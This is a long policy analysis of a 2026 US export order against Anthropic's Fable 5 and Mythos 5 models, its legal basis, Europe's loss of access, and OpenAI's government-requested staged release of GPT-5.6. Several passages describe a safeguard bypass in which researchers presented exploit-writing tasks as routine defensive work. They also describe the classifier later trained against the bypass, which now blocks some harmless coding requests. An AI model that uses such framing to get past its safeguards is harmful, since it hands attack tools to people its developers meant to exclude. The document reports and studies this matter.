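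The essay answers the distillation argument by comparing a chatbot to object code, the form of software that computers run and people mostly cannot read. An engineer can slowly work back from object code to something like the readable source code that programmers write, yet the bureau left object code out of the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a chatbot one.

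Lutnick named the two models but did not restrict any of their answers or identify a controlled item that those answers might help somebody build. His use of section 744.22 is also strange. The section deals with military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to Britons and Canadians without saying what military-intelligence use he had in mind.

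The regulations also exempt software that is already in wide circulation. For Fable 5, Anthropic could have used this as a fallback, arguing that if access counts as release, it had released the model worldwide three days earlier. The exemption would not have helped with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could access.

The Harvard essay has the better argument about the letter Lutnick sent. Rozenshtein's reasoning could support an order against specific kinds of output, backed by evidence that Anthropic's safeguards let them through, but Commerce did not issue that order. He also acknowledges that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use of controlled technology under the export rules. The House would have had little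 reason to pass it if the bureau could already control such use.

Other specialists were blunter. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. If he was right, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running and barred its foreign employees from accessing the weights. But Anthropic had just been threatened with prosecution on a Friday evening and was preparing a share sale, so it had good reason not to rely on that reading.

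One customer, the US company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the judge never had to decide whether using a hosted model is an export.

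### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The letter gave no reasons, and officials gave differing explanations elsewhere. Sacks blamed the bypass, which he said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Tom's Hardware, he said the government had acted reluctantly and would like to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem, adding that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". But an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Repairing Fable 5's safeguards would not meet that condition.

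Citing unnamed sources, Semafor reported a further suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

The bypass also cannot explain the whole order. Amazon had got around the safeguards on Fable 5, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. Officials more likely included Mythos 5 because they worried about what foreign users could do with the underlying model. They had some reason to worry, since US security agencies had reported how quickly Mythos found flaws in government systems, and the dispute over the Korean company had made officials doubt how carefully Anthropic chose its foreign partners.

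Anthropic's reply was almost entirely about the bypass. On the night of the shutdown, it wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. In more detailed tests it published on 30 June, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

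The fact that the flaws were already known is weaker evidence than it sounds. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that Amazon's researchers had chosen code with known flaws and planted others in new code. That is a sensible way to test a model because the researchers can check its answers, but it gave Fable 5 no chance to find anything new. The comparison with other models is much better evidence. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, an attacker gains nothing by tricking Fable 5 into writing it.

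The comparison does not show what the same trick would have produced on harder targets, where Fable 5's underlying model is much stronger than Haiku. Anthropic replies that the technique unlocked only requests that were probably harmless and that it had blocked as a precaution. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, made a similar point to Axios. He thought the government was alarmed because Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real. Such a demonstration can guide an attacker, but it also helps a defender test a repair. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn one into a complete attack without human help, and that Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to search something as large as the whole Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers.

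In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability, whether or not other models have it too. Anthropic argued on the first basis. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second too easily, because a government cannot take an ability back once it has spread, and waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean acting too late. This worry is strongest for weights, which anyone can copy. A provider can switch off a hosted model at any time, but an attacker who has already obtained an exploit from it will still have the exploit.

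Administration officials seem to have held a mixture of the two views. One told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not exceed the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government before release. This would justify some control over Mythos-level models even if the Amazon report was trivial, but it does not explain the emergency. The model was as capable on 9 June, when officials let the launch go ahead, as on 12 June. The government's confidence in the safeguards had changed, and the public evidence about those safeguards favours Anthropic.

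But the company had helped to create the alarm by saying publicly for two months that Mythos was too dangerous for general use. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post by the security researcher Peter Girnus, saying that a company that keeps calling its product a munition will eventually find a government that believes it.

Some critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first US company to receive that designation. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to drop Anthropic. Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection.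 The White House had been repairing relations with the company that spring, and it later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 as well, so a grudge explains the order at most in part. The bad relationship may help explain why the two sides could not settle a disputed test report over the phone.

### Objections from security researchers

On Sunday 14 June, Stamos and a loose group of security specialists published an open letter asking Lutnick to reverse the order. They argued that it had taken the best tools from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", since GPT-5.5, Kimi and Anthropic's older models could do the same work. They added that Chinese models were only months behind. More than 40 people had signed by Sunday evening. Cybersecurity Dive counted 76 signatures on Monday morning, and the total later passed 100, according to SC Media. The signers included executives and researchers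 from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia.

The signatories know what defenders need, but nearly all of them signed without having read Amazon's report, so their number is poor evidence about the bypass. They also described the Mythos models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does both better than any other model. Independent tests of the earlier Mythos Preview support Anthropic, at least on exploits.

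Katie Moussouris, founder of the company Luta Security, believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Anthropic had given it to her privately, so she was not a neutral choice, but she also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. In her view, the researchers had asked for help finding a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair, which is the kind of help defenders need every day. Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to provide it without making the model worse at defence.

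Moussouris had seen a similar problem in 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that the controls also covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks. She and other experts then spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work. She expected the June order to hinder defenders in the same way without slowing attackers, who could use foreign and open-weight models that US export law does not cover. Her argument is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, which no public model could yet fully replace for defenders or attackers.

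Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, raised a different concern, that AI companies would become less open with the government about their models. Amazon's researchers had found a weakness and reported it to the developer, as safety testers should. If such a report can take a product off the market within two days, developers have a reason to keep outside testers away.

### Congress and the Commerce Department's answer

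Four members of the House, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, gives the text. They asked what facts the department had relied on to find a risk of military-intelligence use, and whether it had checked if other models could do the same things. They also asked when it had first raised its concerns with Anthropic and what the company would have to do to get the order lifted. Other questions were about whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, which in their reading the 2018 Act requires before the department can control an emerging technology. They asked for a reply by 26 June.

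Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered some of this in July before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global reported that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and said no such review was necessary, because "is informed" letters do not follow the procedure for licence applications. But the four members had asked about a different procedure, the one for declaring something an emerging technology.

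When asked whether his bureau had analysed the model itself, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, but he did not publish its assessment. On 30 June, the day the dispute ended, Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed failure had prompted the order.

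Criticism at the hearing came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should be examining the bureau's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not mean more national security.

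Anthropic objected to the procedure, not to the government's power to block models. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June had instead set up a voluntary arrangement that let developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the letter amounted to the compulsory approval system that the executive order had disclaimed.

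Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not come forward.

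## What European users lost, and how access came back

From 12 to 26 June, Europeans were hardly worse off than Americans, because Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, even though the US order covered only foreigners. On 26 June, the US government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. European organisations were still waiting for it after the order had ended.

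Anthropic's inability to check users' nationality probably helped Europe. American customers, security researchers and members of Congress objected to the order, and one US company sued to cancel it. If Anthropic had been able to check, Americans would have kept Fable 5 and had much less reason to complain. Under a future order, a provider that can establish nationality could cut off Europeans alone. Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls for doing so.

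### Subscribers and companies

Ordinary subscribers and developers lost Fable 5 after three days of access. They had never had Mythos 5. Anthropic's older models kept working, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight models. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026), an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, therefore expected little economic harm in the short run. He considered GPT-5.5 comparable to Fable 5 and noted that companies often prefer a cheaper model that does the job to the most capable one. He made an exception for some uses in cyber defence. This exception mattered mainly for Mythos, because Fable 5 refused much of that work anyway.

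The most alarming claim came from Al Carns, a member of the British Parliament, who said that the country's hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). They had lost access, like everyone else, but the article does not name a hospital or describe any harm to patients. A hospital is unlikely to have come to depend on the model within three days of its release.

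Companies that bought Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services lost access too. Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, reports that Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers and that its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in a year. She calls its foreign customers, including many of Europe's 500 largest companies, collateral damage in a dispute between Anthropic and the White House. She does not identify any company that lost money. In her account, executives were unsettled to discover that a foreign government could switch off a tool they used every day, without warning or appeal.

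Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty and is chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, told her that this was a possibility "almost nobody took seriously until this weekend". Arno Schäfer, chief executive of the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, said customers now saw dependence on US technology as a business risk. He had an interest in saying this, because UpCloud sells an alternative to American cloud services. Birchall also cites a survey by the cloud platform CUDO Compute in which 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep their AI work in the UK, while 43% still put cost and performance first.

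These worries are more about the next cut-off than the June one. Jonas Geiping, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, warned that a shutdown could seriously damage the European economy if businesses can no longer work without strong AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Shamir thought Europe had not reached that point, because public administrations and critical infrastructure did not yet rely heavily on American models. The June order removed two models that were three days old and left their predecessors running, so it disrupted users about as little as a cut-off could. An order against every model a company has used for two years would do far more damage, but how much is hard to estimate from the June episode.

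### Security teams and the older Mythos

Security firms and operators of critical systems had more to lose, because some of them could use Mythos. About 200 organisations were in Anthropic's Project Glasswing by 12 June, and most used the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to only a few of them, and it did not name any European recipients.

Press accounts conflict over whether the shutdown reached that older model. Bloomberg reported that several members could still use Mythos Preview. Cisco confirmed on the record that it still had access, as did Dragos, an American company that protects industrial systems. Anthropic would not comment. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* and heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* all draw on the Bloomberg report, so they add little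 independent support.

Mythos Preview therefore stayed available to at least some American members. The Commerce Department's order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic seems to have treated the older model as exempt. If Anthropic had applied the order to Mythos Preview, it would have had to work out which of Cisco's employees were foreign.

It is still unknown whether European members kept Mythos Preview. Those that reportedly joined on 2 June still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, so some may not have had access yet when the order came ten days later. Techzine wrote that the cut-off affected "European participants", but it named only ENISA.

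According to The Next Web, American security companies kept their access while a European agency lost its own, a pattern the export rule would suggest. Two companies and one agency are too few to establish a pattern, especially under an order that did not mention Mythos Preview. The article's stronger point is that Anthropic was deciding case by case who could use the model, without publishing its criteria. If a European member did lose access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's caution probably contributed as much as the government's order.

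The evidence of harm to defenders is mostly warnings. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said that the halt would shorten the time companies had to prepare before attackers learned to use such models. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), she also expected a broad restriction to slow patching and divide teams that include foreign staff. Those effects are plausible, but she did not point to an attack that succeeded because a defender lacked Mythos 5. Such an attack would be hard to identify over less than three weeks, since many organisations take longer than that to install an available patch.

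### ENISA's lost invitation

ENISA had not begun to use Mythos before the order. Digital Watch reported that an ENISA official said in early June that the agency did not have active access. Although heise online counted ENISA among the Glasswing members that lost access after the order, the agency lost an offer of access, and the practical harm was a delay in testing.

Reports differ on when ENISA lost the offer. Techzine puts Anthropic's notice in the week of the order. The Next Web puts it on a Friday a few days after a meeting between the two sides, and its article *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* places that meeting in the week after the order. ENISA, the first EU agency invited, was left with no date for access.

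### Europeans working in the United States

A French engineer in California without a green card lost Fable 5 on the same evening as her American colleagues. Anthropic could apply the order as written only to its own staff, because it knew their immigration status. Its foreign employees could no longer use models that some of them had helped to build, but the order did not stop American employees from using them.

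Shamir thought this made a quick settlement likely, because keeping foreign staff away from the newest models would be like telling Anthropic to stop developing AI. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, saw a chance for European, Canadian and Asian laboratories to recruit these employees. But the council also conceded in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that France has very few jobs at the frontier of AI, apart from those at Mistral, AMI Labs and a few other exceptions. The US government lifted the restriction on Anthropic's foreign staff after two weeks, at least for Mythos 5, so they had little time to consider moving.

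### How Europe reacted

In the European Commission's cautious first response, spokesman Thomas Regnier said over the weekend that emergency measures against dangerous models "should not be discriminatory against partners". He also described the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the NIS2 Directive as tools for managing this kind of risk on Europe's own terms, according to Jones (2026), in *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive*. Those laws do help manage the risk that somebody misuses a model, but they help much less with the risk of losing access to one, since none of them obliges an American company to keep serving European customers.

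On Monday 15 June, Virkkunen wrote on social media that "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk". AFP's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that she called for cooperation on powerful models and, in the same statement, for swift adoption of the Tech Sovereignty Package. The package would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI, but the European Parliament and the member states still had to agree to it.

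Under the Commerce Department's letter, a German needed the same licence as a Russian. The letter did not single out Europeans as dangerous, although Virkkunen defended Europe as if it had. Being a trusted partner did not help Britain either. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that the US refused the British government's request for an exemption, even though the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

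French politicians reacted most sharply. At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron said that France would not buy American companies' models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". Gabriel Attal, a candidate to succeed him, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Former prime minister Édouard Philippe likened AI to electricity, as infrastructure that can be unplugged by whoever controls it. Politicians on the nationalist right, including Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, also called for European AI.

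In *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, condemned Trump's decision to restrict "European access" to the models. That wording makes the order sound as if it targeted Europe. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the Parliament, said that Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. She also argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak. Shamir objected that defenders need the best models to find flaws before attackers do. Salla's two positions are compatible, but most of her colleagues were asking for more access to Mythos.

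Experts disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that European models could compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He preferred that Europe secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Under the June order, Anthropic could not have honoured a contract with a European customer without breaking US law, so contracts alone would not have secured access. The trade threats are the part of Röttger's proposal that might influence the US government.

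The French AI and Digital Council warned that hosting American services in data centres on French soil would give France something to bargain with but would not prevent a cut-off, because the US government can give orders to an American company wherever its computers are. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, proposed moving Anthropic's headquarters to the EU. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* dismissed the idea as unrealistic, citing the company's patriotism and likely retaliation from the Trump administration.

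### The partial permission of 26 June

Talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department produced a first result after two weeks. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick, while Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks as saying that this reduced friction.

In a letter dated 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in its Annex A. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026) cites a source who said that more than 100 companies and institutions had access, many of them from the Fortune 500 list of the largest US companies. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government did not publish the names, but Chatham House's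 *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) states that all were American.

No European organisation is known to have received Mythos 5 under this permission, but individual Europeans could use it through their employers. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes the clause that extended the permission to the listed organisations' "foreign national employees" and to Anthropic's own. A Spanish analyst could therefore use Mythos 5 if she worked for an American bank that the US government had approved, but not if she worked for an unapproved bank in Madrid. The clause covered exports as well as use inside the United States, so its wording might even have allowed her to use the model from the American bank's Madrid office.

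Everyone else still needed a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable 5, the version Anthropic had made safe for the public. This order makes sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than they trusted any safeguard. But the return of Mythos 5 did not help European companies, because most of them could have used only Fable 5.

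Regnier's complaint about discrimination also became a fair description of events at this point, because American infrastructure companies now had a tool for finding software flaws and their European counterparts could not get it. Until then, the order's terms had been discriminatory, but the shutdown had affected everyone.

### The letter of 30 June and its conditions

Lutnick withdrew the June order on 30 June, so nobody needed a licence to export either model or to let a foreigner use it. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to work with the US government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government.

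The letter left open the possibility of another block. In it, Lutnick reserved the right to require licences again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The first condition is broad enough to cover almost anything. Under the second, a company in Lyon could lose access to Fable 5 because Anthropic had broken a commitment to the US government, even though the Lyon company had no part in it.

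Anthropic published a longer list of commitments on the same day. It promised to give US officials earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, to test before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and to share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It offered staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. Anthropic said it hoped the commitments might become a template for global coordination, but it made them to the US government, and European authorities gained no right to test a model early or to be told about a jailbreak.

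The company also trained a new classifier for Fable 5 to recognise the trick that Amazon's researchers had used. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, it passes the request to the older Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Fable 5 now blocks more harmless requests than before, and Anthropic warned that some routine coding and debugging would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. This is the best-documented loss to ordinary users that outlasted the shutdown, and it affected Americans too.

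To make another dispute like this less likely, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. It might score higher on the third, because presenting a task as routine defensive work takes little skill. An agreed scale would have given Amodei and Bessent more specific criteria on 12 June, when they argued over whether the bypass was "narrow". But the companies are writing the scale, and the US government has not promised to follow it.

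### What came back in July

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, first in Anthropic's apps and its service for developers. Subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and had to buy credits after that. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services got it back soon afterwards, and that there were complaints within days that the model had become worse.

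Mythos 5 did not return to Europe with it. On 30 June, Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations had Mythos 5 back and that it was still coordinating with the government on access for the other American and international members of Project Glasswing. The next day it announced that it had restored access to both models, but Techzine reports that after 30 June Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

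Until 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence to give a European organisation access to Mythos 5. After that it did not, so any further delay was the company's own decision, though it was consulting the US government, which had just reserved the right to block the model again. ENISA waited until September for access.

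## OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request

On 26 June 2026, the day the Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners instead of to the public. The US government had asked for this limit but not ordered it. Almost everyone else, European or American, waited until 9 July for access.

### What the government asked for

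Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to start with a small set of government-approved partners while the administration worked out how to test new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told his staff about the limited release the same day, The Information reported.

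A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. During the dispute with Anthropic, an official had already said that any model at that level would have to go through the government. OpenAI's own tests partly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. But when OpenAI tried Sol on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit without assembling a complete attack on its own.

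OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, so the talks began before the June order against Anthropic. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

Accounts of that approval differ in tone. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. The Decoder reported that Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. It is not known whether officials turned anyone down.

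The government's request probably accounts for most or all of the delay. Altman posted that the limited preview was "bad news" and that OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day. However, OpenAI's announcement also presents the phased release as a precaution, on the grounds that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model.

### Who got in, and when Europe did

It is unclear whether any European organisation was among the first users, as OpenAI did not name its partners (Quartz, 2026). *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published the same day by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning American think tank, described them as "a small set of US companies", but qualified this with "it appears" and gave no list. OpenAI complained that this kind of process keeps the best tools from "global partners who need them", which also suggests that few foreign users,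 if any, had access. The group may have been slightly wider than 20 companies, since *GPT 5.6 release*, a Substack post by ndurner, names three individuals with early access.

The partners could use GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's service for developers, its programming tool Codex, or Amazon's Bedrock platform. ChatGPT subscribers did not yet have access. OpenAI had hoped to add more companies the following week, but on 8 July *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) still put the number of partners at about 20.

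The Commission presented its Action Plan in Strasbourg on 7 July, when most Europeans still had no access to GPT-5.6. Late that day, OpenAI announced that it would release all three versions on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms that it did. Ndurner described the release as general and international, and there is no sign of a later date for Europe. Europeans outside the preview therefore waited 13 days, as long as most Americans did.

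The limited release caused little practical loss, because GPT-5.5 stayed online throughout and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The broad release helped European security teams considerably, as they were still waiting for Mythos. Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it came close to that model on at least one test of exploit writing. OpenAI warned that Sol's safeguards might block some legitimate security work, so it was not a full substitute.

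### How a request differs from an order

In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick cited a law, required a licence and threatened penalties, and outsiders challenged the letter in court and in Congress. The government published no comparable document about GPT-5.6. A company in Munich that wanted the model on 27 June had no licence to apply for and no order to challenge. OpenAI had agreed to the limit, and a company can generally choose its first customers. Anyone who wanted to sue the government would first have had to show that its request was really an order.

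Some evidence suggests that the request was close to an order. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that, according to a source, Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. Less than two weeks before Altman spoke to Lutnick about GPT-5.6, Lutnick had signed the letter that took a competitor's best models off the market. OpenAI called its limited release voluntary and said that cooperating was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. It may well have believed this, but it also had good reason to expect that refusing would harm it more than a short delay would.

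The June order applied to people by nationality, whereas access to GPT-5.6 depended on a list. An American company left off the list was no better off than a German company left off it. That is fairer to Europeans in principle, but unfair treatment would be harder to detect. If an official had objected to a European company, OpenAI could have left it off the list, and the company might never have known.

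The Record distinguishes the "export restrictions" on Anthropic's models from "other restrictions" on GPT-5.6, but describes both as "imposed and then withdrawn". "Restrictions" fairly describes what users experienced, but "imposed" is misleading for GPT-5.6 because OpenAI limited the release itself after the government asked, and there was no legal measure to withdraw. The article also says that foreign nationals, including EU customers, could not get access during "the restriction". That describes the terms of the June order, but nobody has shown that nationality determined who could use GPT-5.6.

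Axios reported that the government had given the release a "green light" after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions during the tests. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This is hard to reconcile with the account that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to approve the model, or with Altman's memo about approving customers one by one.

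### The voluntary framework

The official was relying on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to advance American AI, strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

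Trump's order gave several agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for models with advanced cyber capabilities, which it calls covered frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold for those capabilities, using classified tests. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

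Under the framework, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the time before a broad release. There is no limit on how long those partners can have the model to themselves. For example, a developer could give the government a finished model on 1 March, let partners use it from 31 March and open it to the public on 31 May. This would comply with the framework, but a European company outside the partner group would have waited three months.

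In the order, Trump told the homeland security secretary to help American agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. His examples were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order does not exclude foreign partners, but meeting their needs is not its purpose, and it contains no similar instruction for hospitals or banks in allied countries.

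OpenAI released GPT-5.6 before the framework existed and described the limited preview as a temporary step while it helped to develop the framework. In July the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the government had published none of the procedures, standards or definitions. The administration finished the framework in early August and does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). European customers therefore cannot look up whether the next version of a model they use will need a review, or what the reviewers will look for.

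Joseph Hoefer, the strategist who had analysed the June order, described the framework to Axios as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism". The framework states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. Another source said the framework depended on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". This is a strong incentive to cooperate for a company that sells to the government and has just seen what happened to Anthropic.

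### Whether the US now licenses models

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" (Conner, 2026). In that paper, *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, he also asks which models the unpublished framework covers and who has access to it. He had made the full argument in August in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

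Conner concedes that no single step created such a system, but he argues that the government now decides what standards the most capable models must meet, who can use them first and when the public gets them. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to any developer that declines to cooperate. He adds that secrecy invites abuse, since a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own, or give one political party early access before an election. Both cases are hypothetical, and he has no evidence that either has happened.

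People on the other side of American politics have reached a similar conclusion. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. The post from the Foundation for American Innovation called the executive order a de facto involuntary licensing regime and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

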